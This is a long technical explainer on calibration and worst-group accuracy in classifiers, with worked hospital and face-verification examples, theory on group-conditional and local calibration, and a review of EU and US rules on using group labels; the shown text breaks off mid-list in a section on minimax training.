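# Improving worst-group accuracy and calibration with and without group labels

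## Calibration, worst-group performance and missing group labels

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as sick or healthy, or likely to repay a loan or not. It learns from past cases with recorded categories, and its developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of new cases it gets right. This average can hide poor performance on a minority group. Face verification, for example, means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In *FairCal*, Salvador, Cairns and colleagues (2021) set the threshold of an existing model so that it wrongly accepted 5% of the pairs showing different people. At that setting, a false match was 15 times as likely for Black people as for white people.

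One remedy is to retrain the model, but this takes a lot of compute and requires access to training data. A post-hoc correction takes less compute because it changes only a trained model's outputs or its last layer. The obvious correction treats each group separately, but that requires group labels, which record each person's subgroup (by ethnicity, sex or age band, say) and are often unavailable. Researchers are therefore interested in corrections that don't need group labels, and in how well they perform compared with corrections that do.

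### A worked example

Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients for a disease, 900 from a larger group and 100 from a smaller one. The classifier gives each patient a score between 0 and 1, intended as an estimate of the probability of disease, and staff call back everyone whose score reaches a threshold of 0.5. Real scores take many values, but this example uses only three to keep the arithmetic simple.

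| Score | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 180 patients, 162 sick | 20 patients, 18 sick | 200 patients, 180 sick (90%) |
| 0.3 | 80 patients, 18 sick | 20 patients, 12 sick | 100 patients, 30 sick (30%) |
| 0.05 | 640 patients, 25 sick | 60 patients, 10 sick | 700 patients, 35 sick (5%) |

Staff call back the 200 patients in the top row and send the rest home. That is the right decision for 915 of the 1,000 patients, an accuracy of 91.5%. Accuracy is 93.2% in the larger group and 76% in the smaller group. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group, here 76%.

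Accuracy lumps two kinds of mistake together. The true positive rate is the share of sick patients whom the classifier flags: 79% in the larger group (162 of 205) and only 45% in the smaller (18 of 40). The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it flags, and here the groups hardly differ, at 2.6% and 3.3%. So the smaller group's trouble is missed disease. (The false negative rate is the same fact from the other side: the classifier misses 55% of that group's sick patients.)

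Unlike these figures, AUROC does not depend on the threshold, because it measures only how well the classifier ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is 0.92 for the larger group and 0.82 for the smaller, so the classifier is worse at distinguishing sick from healthy patients in the smaller group.

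Calibration is a separate property. A classifier is calibrated if, among cases to which it gives probability $p$, a fraction $p$ turn out positive. The right-hand column of the table meets this definition exactly, since 30% of the patients with a score of 0.3 are sick. But in the smaller group, 12 of the 20 patients with that score are sick, or 60%. A doctor who reads 0.3 as a 30% chance of sickness is therefore right on average but underestimates the risk for those patients by a factor of two. Salvador and colleagues also warn that if the same probability means different things for different groups, police officers and judges who use the system have a reason to start taking ethnicity into account themselves.

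The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $n$ cases into $M$ bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average predicted probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{observed}(B_m) - \text{predicted}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

The ECE is zero across all 1,000 patients, but for the smaller group it is $0.2 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.117 = 0.13$. When a bin has few cases, chance alone raises the ECE. *Towards Fair and Calibrated Models* (Brahmbhatt, Rathore and colleagues, 2023) gives a version for problems with many classes, which compares the model's confidence in its top class with how often that class is correct.

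A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless. A program that gave every patient a score of 0.245, the overall share of sick people, would have an ECE of zero but could not separate sick patients from healthy ones. The Brier score reflects both this ability and calibration. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for sick, 0 for healthy), so lower is better. The constant program gets 0.185 and the hospital's classifier gets 0.072. The classifier gets 0.061 on the larger group and 0.176 on the smaller.

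### One map for everybody

Calibration is also the name of the repair. Developers hold back some cases from training, the calibration set, and use them to fit a map from the model's raw score to a better probability. Score-only calibration applies one such map to everybody. There are four standard ways to do it:

- Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, $p = 1/(1+e^{-(as+b)})$, where $s$ is the raw score and the calibration set determines the slope $a$ and the offset $b$.
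- Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs $z_k$, one for each class, by a single number $T$ before turning them into probabilities: $p_k = e^{z_k/T}/\sum_j e^{z_j/T}$. A $T$ above 1 makes the model less confident. With two classes and $T=2$, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75.
- Beta calibration suits scores that already lie between 0 and 1: $p = 1/(1+e^{-(a\ln s - b\ln(1-s) + c)})$. Setting $a=b=1$ and $c=0$ leaves the scores alone, so the method can do nothing where nothing needs doing.
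- Isotonic regression assumes no formula. It finds the step function that never decreases and has the smallest squared error on the calibration set. This makes it the most flexible of the four, and the hungriest for data.

None of the four takes group membership as an input, so two patients with the same score always get the same probability. In the hospital, the scores are already calibrated for patients as a whole, so the best score-only map changes nothing, and the smaller group's 0.3 stays at 0.3. Salvador and colleagues found much the same with faces. When they calibrated on the similarity score alone, the gaps in false positive rates between ethnic groups remained.

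### A separate map for each group

The direct answer is to fit one map per group and, for each new person, apply the map that belongs to that person's group. This is oracle group-conditional calibration, "oracle" for short. Its target is calibration inside every group $a$ separately:

$$\Pr[\,Y=1 \mid \hat{p}=p,\ A=a\,] = p$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $\hat{p}$ the predicted probability and $A$ the group. A model that meets this condition is automatically calibrated overall, as Brahmbhatt and colleagues note. The hospital shows that the reverse fails.

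They also give the simplest case, dual temperature scaling, which fits a temperature for each of two groups and uses the one for the person's group at prediction time. They count it as a major advantage that the predicted class never changes, which leaves accuracy the same, but that is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to raise worst-group accuracy. With two classes, a temperature can move a probability towards or away from 0.5 but not across it, so it can't move the smaller group's patients from 0.3 to 0.6, where they should be.

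A more flexible map can move scores across the threshold. Isotonic regression on the smaller group alone would raise 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.05 to about 0.17, and leave 0.9 unchanged. The middle row is now above the threshold, so staff call back 20 more people. Accuracy in the smaller group rises from 76% to 80%, and its Brier score falls from 0.176 to 0.149. The classifier now catches 30 of the 40 sick patients, up from 18, but it also raises 10 false alarms among the 60 healthy ones, up from 2. The two groups' false positive rates, which were nearly equal, are now far apart. Whether this is a good trade depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a needless recall, which calibration does not measure.

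Brahmbhatt and colleagues call a model fair if it predicts each outcome, within each group, as often as the outcome occurs there, and they prove that calibration within groups guarantees this. In the hospital, the smaller group's original scores add up to 27 expected cases, compared with 40 real ones. After the group-specific map, they add up to 40. But the proof treats each prediction as a random draw from the model's probabilities, so the match can fail with a hard threshold. In the larger group, staff call back 180 people while 205 are sick, and separate calibration doesn't change that.

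### When labels are available

Group labels may be available or missing at four stages: when developers train the model, when they fit the calibrator, when they choose settings (such as how long to train or which of several trained models to keep), and when the system is used on a new person. A group-blind method uses no group labels when developers fit or apply it. Developers may still use group labels to tune it, and researchers differ on whether that counts as using them.

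Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets and drew attention to the use of group labels in choosing a method's settings. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) needs group labels in training because it works by reducing the error of whichever group is doing worst. "Just train twice" (JTT) trains a first model without group labels, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. But researchers who use methods like JTT have generally chosen their settings on a validation set that has group labels. If someone trains fifty models and keeps the one with the best worst-group accuracy, the labels have shaped the result even though no model was trained on them. Yang and colleagues instead choose settings by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on whichever outcome the model gets wrong most often, which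 doesn't require group labels.

The face verification literature divides methods differently. Salvador and colleagues sort them by whether they need the sensitive attribute "during training" or "at test time". One method they compare, AGENDA, trains a small extra network to remove gender information from an existing face model. They list it as needing labels in training, though it uses the labels to correct a face model that has already been trained. Their own method, FairCal, is an example of local calibration, in which the map depends on other features of the input as well as the score. It sorts faces into clusters by appearance and fits one map per cluster.

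So "without group labels" can mean any of the following:

| Method | Labels to train the model? | Labels to fit the correction? | Labels to choose settings? | Labels in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | yes | no correction | yes | no |
| JTT, tuned in the usual way | no | no correction | yes | no |
| JTT, tuned by worst-class accuracy | no | no correction | no | no |
| FairCal | no | no | depends on how the developer picks the number of clusters | no |
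| One temperature per group | no | yes | nothing to choose | yes |

Measuring worst-group accuracy still requires group labels, even when the method does not use them. Researchers therefore test group-blind methods on datasets that have these labels, and set the labels aside until the end. A hospital or bank with no group labels can use such a method, but it cannot check whether worst-group accuracy improved.

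### Groups that include the outcome

"Group" has two meanings in this literature, and whether an oracle is possible depends on which one is used. Most writing on fairness defines a group by an attribute alone, such as ethnicity, sex or age band, while much of the work on robustness combines an attribute with the outcome. The standard example is Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs in which the classifier has to tell land birds from water birds. Most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water, so a model can do well by using the background. Combining the two kinds of bird with the two kinds of background gives four groups. According to Yang and colleagues, the largest has 3,498 of the 4,795 training images and the smallest has 56.

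A close counterpart in medicine is diagnosing a collapsed lung from X-rays. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. A model that learns to spot drains will look accurate but miss the sick patients who have no drain yet, the ones who need a diagnosis. "Sick patients without a chest drain" is a group in this second sense. The image shows whether there is a drain, but placing a patient in the group also requires knowing that the patient is sick, which is what the classifier is meant to determine.

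Oracle calibration makes no sense for such groups. Everyone in the group is sick, so the correct probability is 1 whatever the score, and a system that could look up the group would not need a classifier. The groups are still useful for training and testing, where the outcome is already known.

The choice of group definition also changes worst-group accuracy. In the hospital example, it was 76% with two groups defined by attribute. Splitting each group into sick and healthy patients gives four groups, in which accuracy is the share of sick patients the classifier flags or the share of healthy patients it clears. The lowest of the four accuracies is 45%, for sick patients in the smaller attribute group. Calibrating separately by attribute raises worst-group accuracy from 76% to 80% with two groups and from 45% to 75% with four. These pairs of figures differ only in how groups are defined,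 so worst-group accuracies from a robustness benchmark and a fairness study are not directly comparable.

### Why labels are missing

Salvador and colleagues assume that labels are unavailable and give practical reasons: people have privacy concerns, collecting labels is slow and expensive, and ethnicity does not divide neatly into discrete categories. The last of these would remain even with unlimited money and consent. A map for "Asian" applicants can be right for the category as a whole and wrong for a community within it, in just the way that the hospital's scores were right overall and wrong for the smaller group. (Multicalibration, which asks for approximate calibration on a large collection of overlapping groups at once, is partly a response to this.)

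The law can also restrict the use of group labels. In the European Union, data protection rules put racial or ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation among the "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may process only on specific grounds. Sex and age are not on that list. Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 added a ground for work on bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analysed this provision, which applied only to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or put them on the market.

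The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", has since extended the permission to organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Its recitals explain that bias can also arise from what deployers do, and from systems outside the high-risk class, such as some tools that score applications for public permits. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

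artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* gives the new text. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and six conditions apply:

- no other data, synthetic or anonymised data included, would do the job effectively;
- technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, with pseudonymisation among them;
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access;
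- no other party receives or sees the data;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not do.

For providers and deployers who come under the extension, the article adds that it creates no duty to look for bias.

These conditions fit some of the four moments better than others. An organisation can collect ethnicity for a sample of people, fit or test a correction, and then delete the records. But an oracle requires the ethnicity of every new person for as long as the system runs, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete. Under the first condition, improvements in group-blind corrections may also make it harder to argue that using the labels is strictly necessary.

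US lending law distinguishes more sharply between collecting group labels and using them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, cover all creditors. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's current examiners' manual, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), creditors may not ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The exceptions are mostly for compliance checks, such as a lender's test of its own practices.

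Home loans are the large exception. A lender that receives an application to buy or refinance a main residence must ask for ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age, according to *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024) from the FDIC, a federal bank supervisor. Applicants may decline, but the lender must then note ethnicity, race and sex as far as it can from appearance or surname, so some of the labels in US mortgage data are loan officers' guesses. Even a lender that holds the labels may not consider race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless the law says otherwise. This appears to rule out an oracle by race when the decision is made. It is less clear whether a lender may fit a correction using race labels and then apply it to everyone without them. A statistically sound credit scoring system may use age, provided that being elderly never counts against the applicant.

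A separate provision requires lenders to collect data on applicants for small-business loans. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* records that a rule of 1 May 2026 ended the use of finer subcategories of race and ethnicity in this data, and KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* gives 1 January 2028 as the first compliance date. The data will therefore not distinguish between communities within a broad category.

A second change affects whether lenders look for gaps at all. Regulation B used to contain an "effects test", under which a practice that harmed one group without good justification could break the law even if nobody intended the harm. The CFPB removed the test in April 2026, and the amended rule took effect on 21 July. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others have sued to overturn it, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will run until 12 January 2027. In the meantime,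 lenders have less reason under this statute to check whether their models unintentionally serve one group badly.

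## Theory: what a calibration step can and cannot change

A calibration map can use the score alone, the score and the group, or the score and other features of the case, and what it can change depends on which of these inputs it uses. Most of the results below assume unlimited calibration data, so that each map is as good as its inputs allow.

### Maps that use only the score

A strictly increasing map $g$ keeps patients in the same order, because $g(s_1) > g(s_2)$ exactly when $s_1 > s_2$. For example, a patient with a score of 0.3 still ranks above one with a score of 0.05 after both scores are mapped. AUROC depends on the scores only through comparisons like this, one for each pair of a sick and a healthy patient, so it stays the same. This holds for the whole hospital, for each group, and for pairs with one patient from each group. If a classifier ranks patients in the smaller group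 badly, no increasing map that uses only the score can improve that ranking.

Isotonic regression is slightly different because its map has flat stretches, which give different scores the same probability. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that with any map that never decreases, each cut-off on the new scores selects the same cases as some cut-off on the old ones. AUROC therefore changes only through ties, but the change can be large when there are few distinct scores. Suppose that, by chance, the hospital's calibration set showed less disease at 0.3 than at 0.05. Isotonic regression would give both scores the same probability, and the smaller group's AUROC would fall from 0.82 to 0.71.

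Platt scaling also preserves the ranking only if its slope $a$ is positive, and beta calibration is guaranteed to do so only if neither $a$ nor $b$ is negative. Software does not always enforce these conditions. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, note that their implementation of beta calibration does not constrain the weights, so it may not preserve the ranking.

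For yes-or-no decisions, score-only calibration amounts to choosing a threshold. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, start from the standard rule for acting on a true probability, which is to act when it reaches

$$t^* = \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a missed case}}$$

The best threshold $t^*$ on the calibrated score is 0.5 if false alarms and missed cases are equally bad, and 0.2 if a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. It can be proved that no rule based on the score alone beats calibrating the score and then applying $t^*$. But if the share of positives rises with the score, moving the threshold on the raw score gives the same decisions.

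A single threshold can still raise worst-group accuracy. If the hospital lowers its threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, accuracy in the smaller group rises from 76% to 80%, as much as it did with a separate isotonic map. But accuracy in the larger group falls from 93.2% to 88.3%, because 62 of the 80 extra people staff call back in that group are healthy. Calibration would not lead to this choice, since a score of 0.3 is already the correct probability for patients as a whole. The hospital would have to decide that missed cases matter more than unnecessary callbacks, or that the smaller group matters more than the larger one.

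### Moving cases across the cut-off

Temperature scaling cannot move a probability $p$ across 0.5. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are positive when $p$ is above 0.5 and negative when it is below, and dividing them by a positive temperature cannot change their sign.

Adding a single offset to the log-odds fixes most of the smaller group's miscalibration, including the part that affects which patients are called back. A score of 0.3 has log-odds of −0.85. Adding 1.25 gives 0.40, which is a probability of 0.6, the rate of disease among the hospital's smaller-group patients who scored 0.3. The same offset raises 0.05 to 0.16, close to the observed 17%, but it also raises 0.9 to 0.97 when it should have stayed at 0.9.

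Making the temperature depend on the input doesn't remove the limit. In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) train a small network to choose a temperature for each image from the classifier's internal features. They aim to lower confidence where the classifier is probably wrong and raise it where it is probably right. They prove that this adjustment never changes the predicted class.

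However, the ranking of patients can change if their temperatures differ. Suppose two patients have predicted probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, and only the first gets a temperature of 2. The first patient's probability drops to 0.67, below the second's, but both stay above 0.5. Using different temperatures can therefore improve calibration and AUROC, but with two classes and a cut-off of 0.5 it can't improve worst-group accuracy.

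### A separate map for each group

Within any one group, an oracle is a map that depends only on the score. If its maps are increasing, each group's AUROC remains unchanged, at 0.92 and 0.82 in the hospital.

Separate calibration changes how patients from different groups rank against each other. Two patients who both scored 0.3 were tied before it. Afterwards, the one from the smaller group has a probability of 0.6 and the one from the larger group has 0.225 (18 sick out of 80). These changes raise the AUROC for all patients together from 0.90 to 0.92. The classifier is no better at telling sick from healthy patients within each group, though someone who looked only at the overall figure might conclude that it is.

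*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) defines xAUC as the probability that a positive case from one group scores above a negative case from the other. In the hospital, counting ties as half, a sick patient from the smaller group scores above a healthy one from the larger group 83% of the time before separate calibration and 96% after. For a sick patient from the larger group and a healthy one from the smaller group, the figure falls from 91% to 85%.

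*Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) uses the gap between the two directions as a measure of unfairness. In the hospital example, the oracle makes every probability correct for its group, but the gap grows from 0.07 to 0.11 and changes sign. The oracle therefore makes the hospital fairer if fairness is judged by calibration, but less fair if it is judged by the gap.

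### Maps that use other features of the case

Local calibration can change the ranking within a group, as Brown and Russell's method for face verification shows. A face model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scores a pair of photographs by the similarity of their embeddings. The simplest version of the method fits a logistic regression to this similarity and the midpoint of the two embeddings, which carries some information about the kind of faces in the photographs. A pair with lower similarity can then get a higher probability than a pair with higher similarity.

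This local method is a second, small classifier on top of the first. Brown and Russell make the same point and note that a gain in AUROC reflects better discrimination, not calibration alone. Most users would like both, so this is no objection to using the method, but it affects how to interpret a comparison with the oracle. An oracle with increasing maps cannot improve the ranking within a group, so a local method can score better than the oracle on worst-group AUROC or the Brier score without having better calibrated probabilities. Separating the two kinds of gain requires measuring both ranking and calibration.

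### A worked example

Suppose a face verification system gives the same score to 2,000 pairs of photographs, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. In this sample, 90% of the pairs from group A show the same person, but only 30% of those from group B do. The system accepts a pair if its estimated probability of showing the same person is at least 0.5.

A score-only map has to give all 2,000 pairs the same probability, and the calibrated probability is 0.6. The system accepts every pair and is right for 90% of those in A and 30% of those in B.

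Separate maps give 0.9 to A and 0.3 to B. The system now rejects every B pair with this score, and accuracy in B rises to 70%. An oracle does best in this case because the whole problem is a difference between groups. However, the system also rejects the 300 genuine matches in B. If those are people trying to unlock their own phones or cross a border, the change may leave them worse off.

Suppose instead that the rate in B is 50%, and that B's pairs are split evenly between two regions of the input. In one region, such as photographs taken in good light, 80% of the pairs match, and in the other 20% do. Suppose also that A's pairs lie in neither region, so a map that uses the region does not mix the groups.

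The score-only map now gives everyone 0.7. The oracle gives B 0.5, the group's true rate, but accuracy in B is 50% whether the system accepts or rejects. A map that uses the region gives 0.8 in the first region and 0.2 in the second, so the system accepts the first, rejects the second, and is right 80% of the time.

| Rate of matches in B | Map | Probability for B | Accuracy in B | Brier score in B |
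|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | score only | 0.6 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 30% | oracle | 0.3 | 70% | 0.21 |
| 50% (80% and 20%) | score only | 0.7 | 50% | 0.29 |
| 50% (80% and 20%) | oracle | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 50% (80% and 20%) | score and region | 0.8 or 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |

In the second case, the oracle improves B's probabilities, as measured by the Brier score, but it doesn't help anyone decide which pairs to accept.

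### Grouping loss

In both cases, the problem is that pairs with the same score have different chances of being a match. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) studies a general measure of this, the grouping loss. Let $Q$ be the true probability of a positive outcome given everything in the input, $S$ the score, and $C$ the share of positives among cases with that score. $C$ is the average of $Q$ over those cases. For the Brier score, the grouping loss is the variance of $Q$ around $C$, and it is zero only if all cases with the same score have the same true probability.

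The Brier score then splits into three parts, which Charpentier and Fernandes Machado write for two classes as

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2]}_{\text{Brier score}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{chance}}$$

In the second case, if nothing in the input separates group B's pairs further than the two regions do, the three parts for group B under the score-only map are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16, which add up to 0.29. The oracle removes the 0.04, and the map that uses the region removes both the 0.04 and the 0.09. The 0.16 remains because even a pair with an 80% chance of matching sometimes doesn't match, and no calibrator can reduce it without new information.

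Miscalibration is the only part of the loss that a score-only map can reduce. Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2022) prove that such a map never lowers the grouping loss, and raises it if the map merges scores whose observed rates differ. Isotonic regression raised the grouping loss in this way when it merged the hospital's two lower scores.

The grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody knows $Q$ for a real case. The 2022 paper therefore estimates a lower bound. The procedure sorts cases into bins by score, then uses half of the data to split each bin into regions where outcomes seem to differ. It uses the other half to measure how far apart the regions' observed rates are. The estimate must be corrected for chance differences between small regions and for differences in score within a wide bin. The procedure doesn't measure variation inside a region, so the true grouping loss may be larger.

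They tried this on image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs, and most showed substantial grouping loss when tested on paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same objects. For one of them, ConvNeXt Tiny, isotonic regression cut the miscalibration on these renditions from 0.017 to zero, but the estimated grouping loss went from 0.036 to 0.039. On ordinary photographs, the estimate for the same model was only 0.002. A language model that sorted questions by topic followed the same pattern, with no measurable grouping loss on topics it had trained on and 0.015 on new ones. These results show that a model can look perfectly calibrated and still be overconfident about one kind of case and underconfident about another, especially on unfamiliar data. They don't show that any group of people was badly served, because these regions were not demographic groups.

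Grouping loss does not always lead to worse decisions. If B's two regions had rates of 100% and 60%, the system would accept both regions with or without knowing which was which, and accuracy would be 80% either way. Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025) work out how much it can cost. When all mistakes count equally, the accuracy lost at a given score is at most

$$\sqrt{GL + (c - 0.5)^2} - |c - 0.5|$$

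where $GL$ is the grouping loss at that score and $c$ is the calibrated probability. In the second case, $c$ for group B is 0.5 and $GL$ is 0.09, so the limit is 0.30. The oracle loses exactly that, the difference between 80% and 50%. The further $c$ is from the cut-off, the less a given amount of grouping loss can cost. The cases worth splitting into regions are therefore mostly the ones near the threshold.

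The same paper tests whether better recalibration or additional information improves decisions more. It compares nine corrections for six language models on 14 hate speech datasets. Isotonic regression improved decisions more than the other score-only methods, including newer and more elaborate ones. Retraining the last layer, or training a second model on both the input and the score, produced larger gains, but some of these second models took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression.

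The paper also proposes a less resource-intensive option, a form of local calibration that replaces each score with the observed rate among cases with the same score in the same region. It gained less than retraining the last layer. In theory it can only improve decisions, but the observed rates are unreliable if the regions are too small.

This gap between theory and practice applies to every method here. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recalibrated two models on a standard dataset of German loan applicants. Log-loss (a measure of error in predicted probabilities, where lower is better) fell from 0.73 to 0.55 for a logistic regression but rose from 0.52 to 0.63 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. With unlimited data, the best score-only map could not have increased either model's log-loss.

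### Why the oracle is not an upper bound

In the second case above, the oracle gets 50% of B's pairs right, while a map with no group labels gets 80%. The oracle is therefore not always an upper bound, even though it uses true group labels that other methods lack and Brown and Russell describe it as "treated as an upper bound" in face verification.

According to a result from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, the best prediction from a set of information has an expected loss no higher than the best prediction from any subset of it. For the Brier score, the improvement equals the average squared difference between the two predictions. Over all 2,000 pairs in the second case, the best map from the score alone has a Brier score of 0.21. Adding the group lowers this to 0.17, and adding the region as well lowers it to 0.125. So an oracle with flexible enough maps does as well as possible with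 the score and the group, but a method that also uses the rest of the photograph can do better.

Local calibration does not always beat the oracle, however. It uses the region but not the group, while the oracle uses the group but not the region, so neither set of possible maps contains the other. In the example, A's pairs lay outside B's two regions, so the region revealed the group. Suppose A's pairs are instead spread evenly over B's two regions, still with a 90% match rate in each. The map without group labels then averages the two groups, giving 0.85 in one region and 0.55 in the other. The system accepts every pair, and accuracy in B falls back to 50%. The overall Brier score is 0.19, worse than the oracle's 0.17. Local calibration is guaranteed to match the oracle only if its inputs reveal the group, at least as far as the group matters to the outcome.

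A better benchmark would be a calibrator that uses the group label and the other features together. With enough data, it would get 80% of B's pairs right in both versions of the second case. Comparing it with the same calibrator without the label would show how much the label improves accuracy in B, which is 30 percentage points when the groups overlap and zero when they do not.

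## Theory: when calibration reaches groups nobody has labelled

A calibrator does not need group labels if its inputs reveal the group, and the proof takes one line. Most of the research below examines what happens when the proof's assumptions hold only approximately.

### The tower-property argument

Let $X$ be everything the calibrator sees about a case, and let $p(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ be the true probability of a positive outcome given that input. A group $G$ is recoverable if $X$ determines who belongs to it. In that case

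$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid p(X), G] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] \,\big|\, p(X), G\,\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[\,p(X) \mid p(X), G\,] = p(X)$$

The first step uses the tower property, which lets us average outcomes over cases with identical inputs first and then average the results. It applies because $X$ determines both $p(X)$ and $G$, so cases with identical inputs always belong to the same group. The second step substitutes the definition of $p(X)$, and the third holds because $p(X)$ is already known. The result is the condition for calibration within the group.

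Because $p(X)$ doesn't depend on the choice of group, it is calibrated within every recoverable group at once, including groups nobody has thought of. This helps little if the calibrator uses only the score, but one that also uses the patient's X-ray or medical record has a better chance of being calibrated within such groups.

The argument also works for some groups that are not recoverable. Its first step requires only that the outcome be equally likely in every group among cases with identical inputs. For example, if two clinics differ only in how many elderly patients they have, and age is in the record, then $p(X)$ is calibrated at both clinics even if the clinic's name is removed.

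### Where it breaks down

In the first case, the group matters to the outcome but cannot be recovered from the inputs. At a score of 0.3, the hospital's two groups had disease rates of 60% and 22.5%. If nothing in the inputs separates these patients, the true $p(X)$ is 0.3 for all of them, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

A model can also be too simple to use group membership properly, even when it is an input. Suppose two groups are equally large, and half of each has a high level of some blood marker. In the first group, 80% of patients with a high level are sick, compared with 20% of those with a low level. In the second group, the marker is irrelevant, and half the patients are sick at either level. A logistic regression that adds one effect for the marker to one effect for the group will predict a 65% chance of sickness for everyone with a high level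 and 35% for everyone else. Every prediction is 15 percentage points away from the true rate for patients in the same group with the same marker level.

With little data, the model may not find $p(X)$ even if it is flexible enough. The hospital has 20 smaller-group patients with a score of 0.3. If their true rate of disease is 60%, the observed rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

The average in $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ is over one particular population. An exact $p(X)$ stays correct if only the mix of inputs changes, but not if disease becomes more common among patients with the same record. A change in a hidden group's share of those patients can cause this. If the smaller group's share of the patients who score 0.3 rises from 20% to 50%, the rate of disease at that score rises from 30% to 41%, and the model is no longer calibrated even for patients as a whole.

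### How far off an imperfect model can be

Real models only approximate $p(X)$. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove a bound that holds for any score $f(X)$, however the developer obtained it. Their calibration gap is the average distance, over everyone, between a person's score and the rate of positive outcomes among members of the same group with the same score. They show that

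$$\text{calibration gap} \le 4\sqrt{\frac{L(f) - L^*}{\kappa}}$$

where $L(f)$ is the model's expected loss and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the type of loss (1 for squared error).

The term $L(f) - L^*$ is the excess risk, and it is easy to misread. $L^*$ is the loss of $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, A]$, the best predictor that sees both the inputs and the group $A$. A model can therefore be the best possible function of its inputs and still have a large excess. For squared error, Liu and colleagues split the excess into three parts:

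$$L(f) - L^* = \underbrace{L(f) - \min_{h \in F} L(h)}_{\text{too few data}} + \underbrace{\min_{h \in F} L(h) - L(p)}_{\text{model too simple}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, A] \mid X)\bigr]}_{\text{group missing from the inputs}}$$

Here $F$ is the family of models the developer chooses from. More data reduces the first part, a more flexible family reduces the second, and only better inputs reduce the third.

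In the hospital example, if the score is the only input, the first two parts are zero. The Brier score is 0.072, and adding the group as an input would lower it to 0.069, so the excess is 0.003. The bound is then 0.22, far above the actual gap of 0.026. For squared error, the proof also gives a tighter bound without the factor of 4, which comes to 0.056.

For a single group, the bound divides the excess by the group's share of the population before taking the square root. The smaller group is 10% of patients, so the tighter version of the bound limits its gap to 0.18. Its actual gap is 0.13. An excess of about 4% of the total Brier score can therefore leave a small group's probabilities off by 13 percentage points on average.

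Liu and colleagues also show that the square root is unavoidable. They construct problems in which no algorithm that learns a linear score from $n$ examples can reliably get the gap below the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the smallest group has share $q$, it has $qn$ examples, and its gap is at least of the order of $1/\sqrt{qn}$. Halving that gap then takes four times as many examples from the group.

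Their experiments were more encouraging. They trained logistic regressions to predict which of 48,842 people earned more than $50,000 a year, and which of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. The scores were fairly well calibrated for many groups, sometimes even when the model was not given the group attribute. An earlier version of the paper, *Group calibration is a byproduct of unconstrained learning* (2018), concludes that developers needn't know in advance which groups they care about, provided the model can infer group membership from the features.

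### When ordinary training is already best for the worst group

A similar argument applies to worst-group performance. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. Minimax training, such as group DRO, instead minimises the loss of the worst-served group. Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, prove that the two give the same worst-group loss under two conditions:

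- some function in the model family identifies each group from the inputs;
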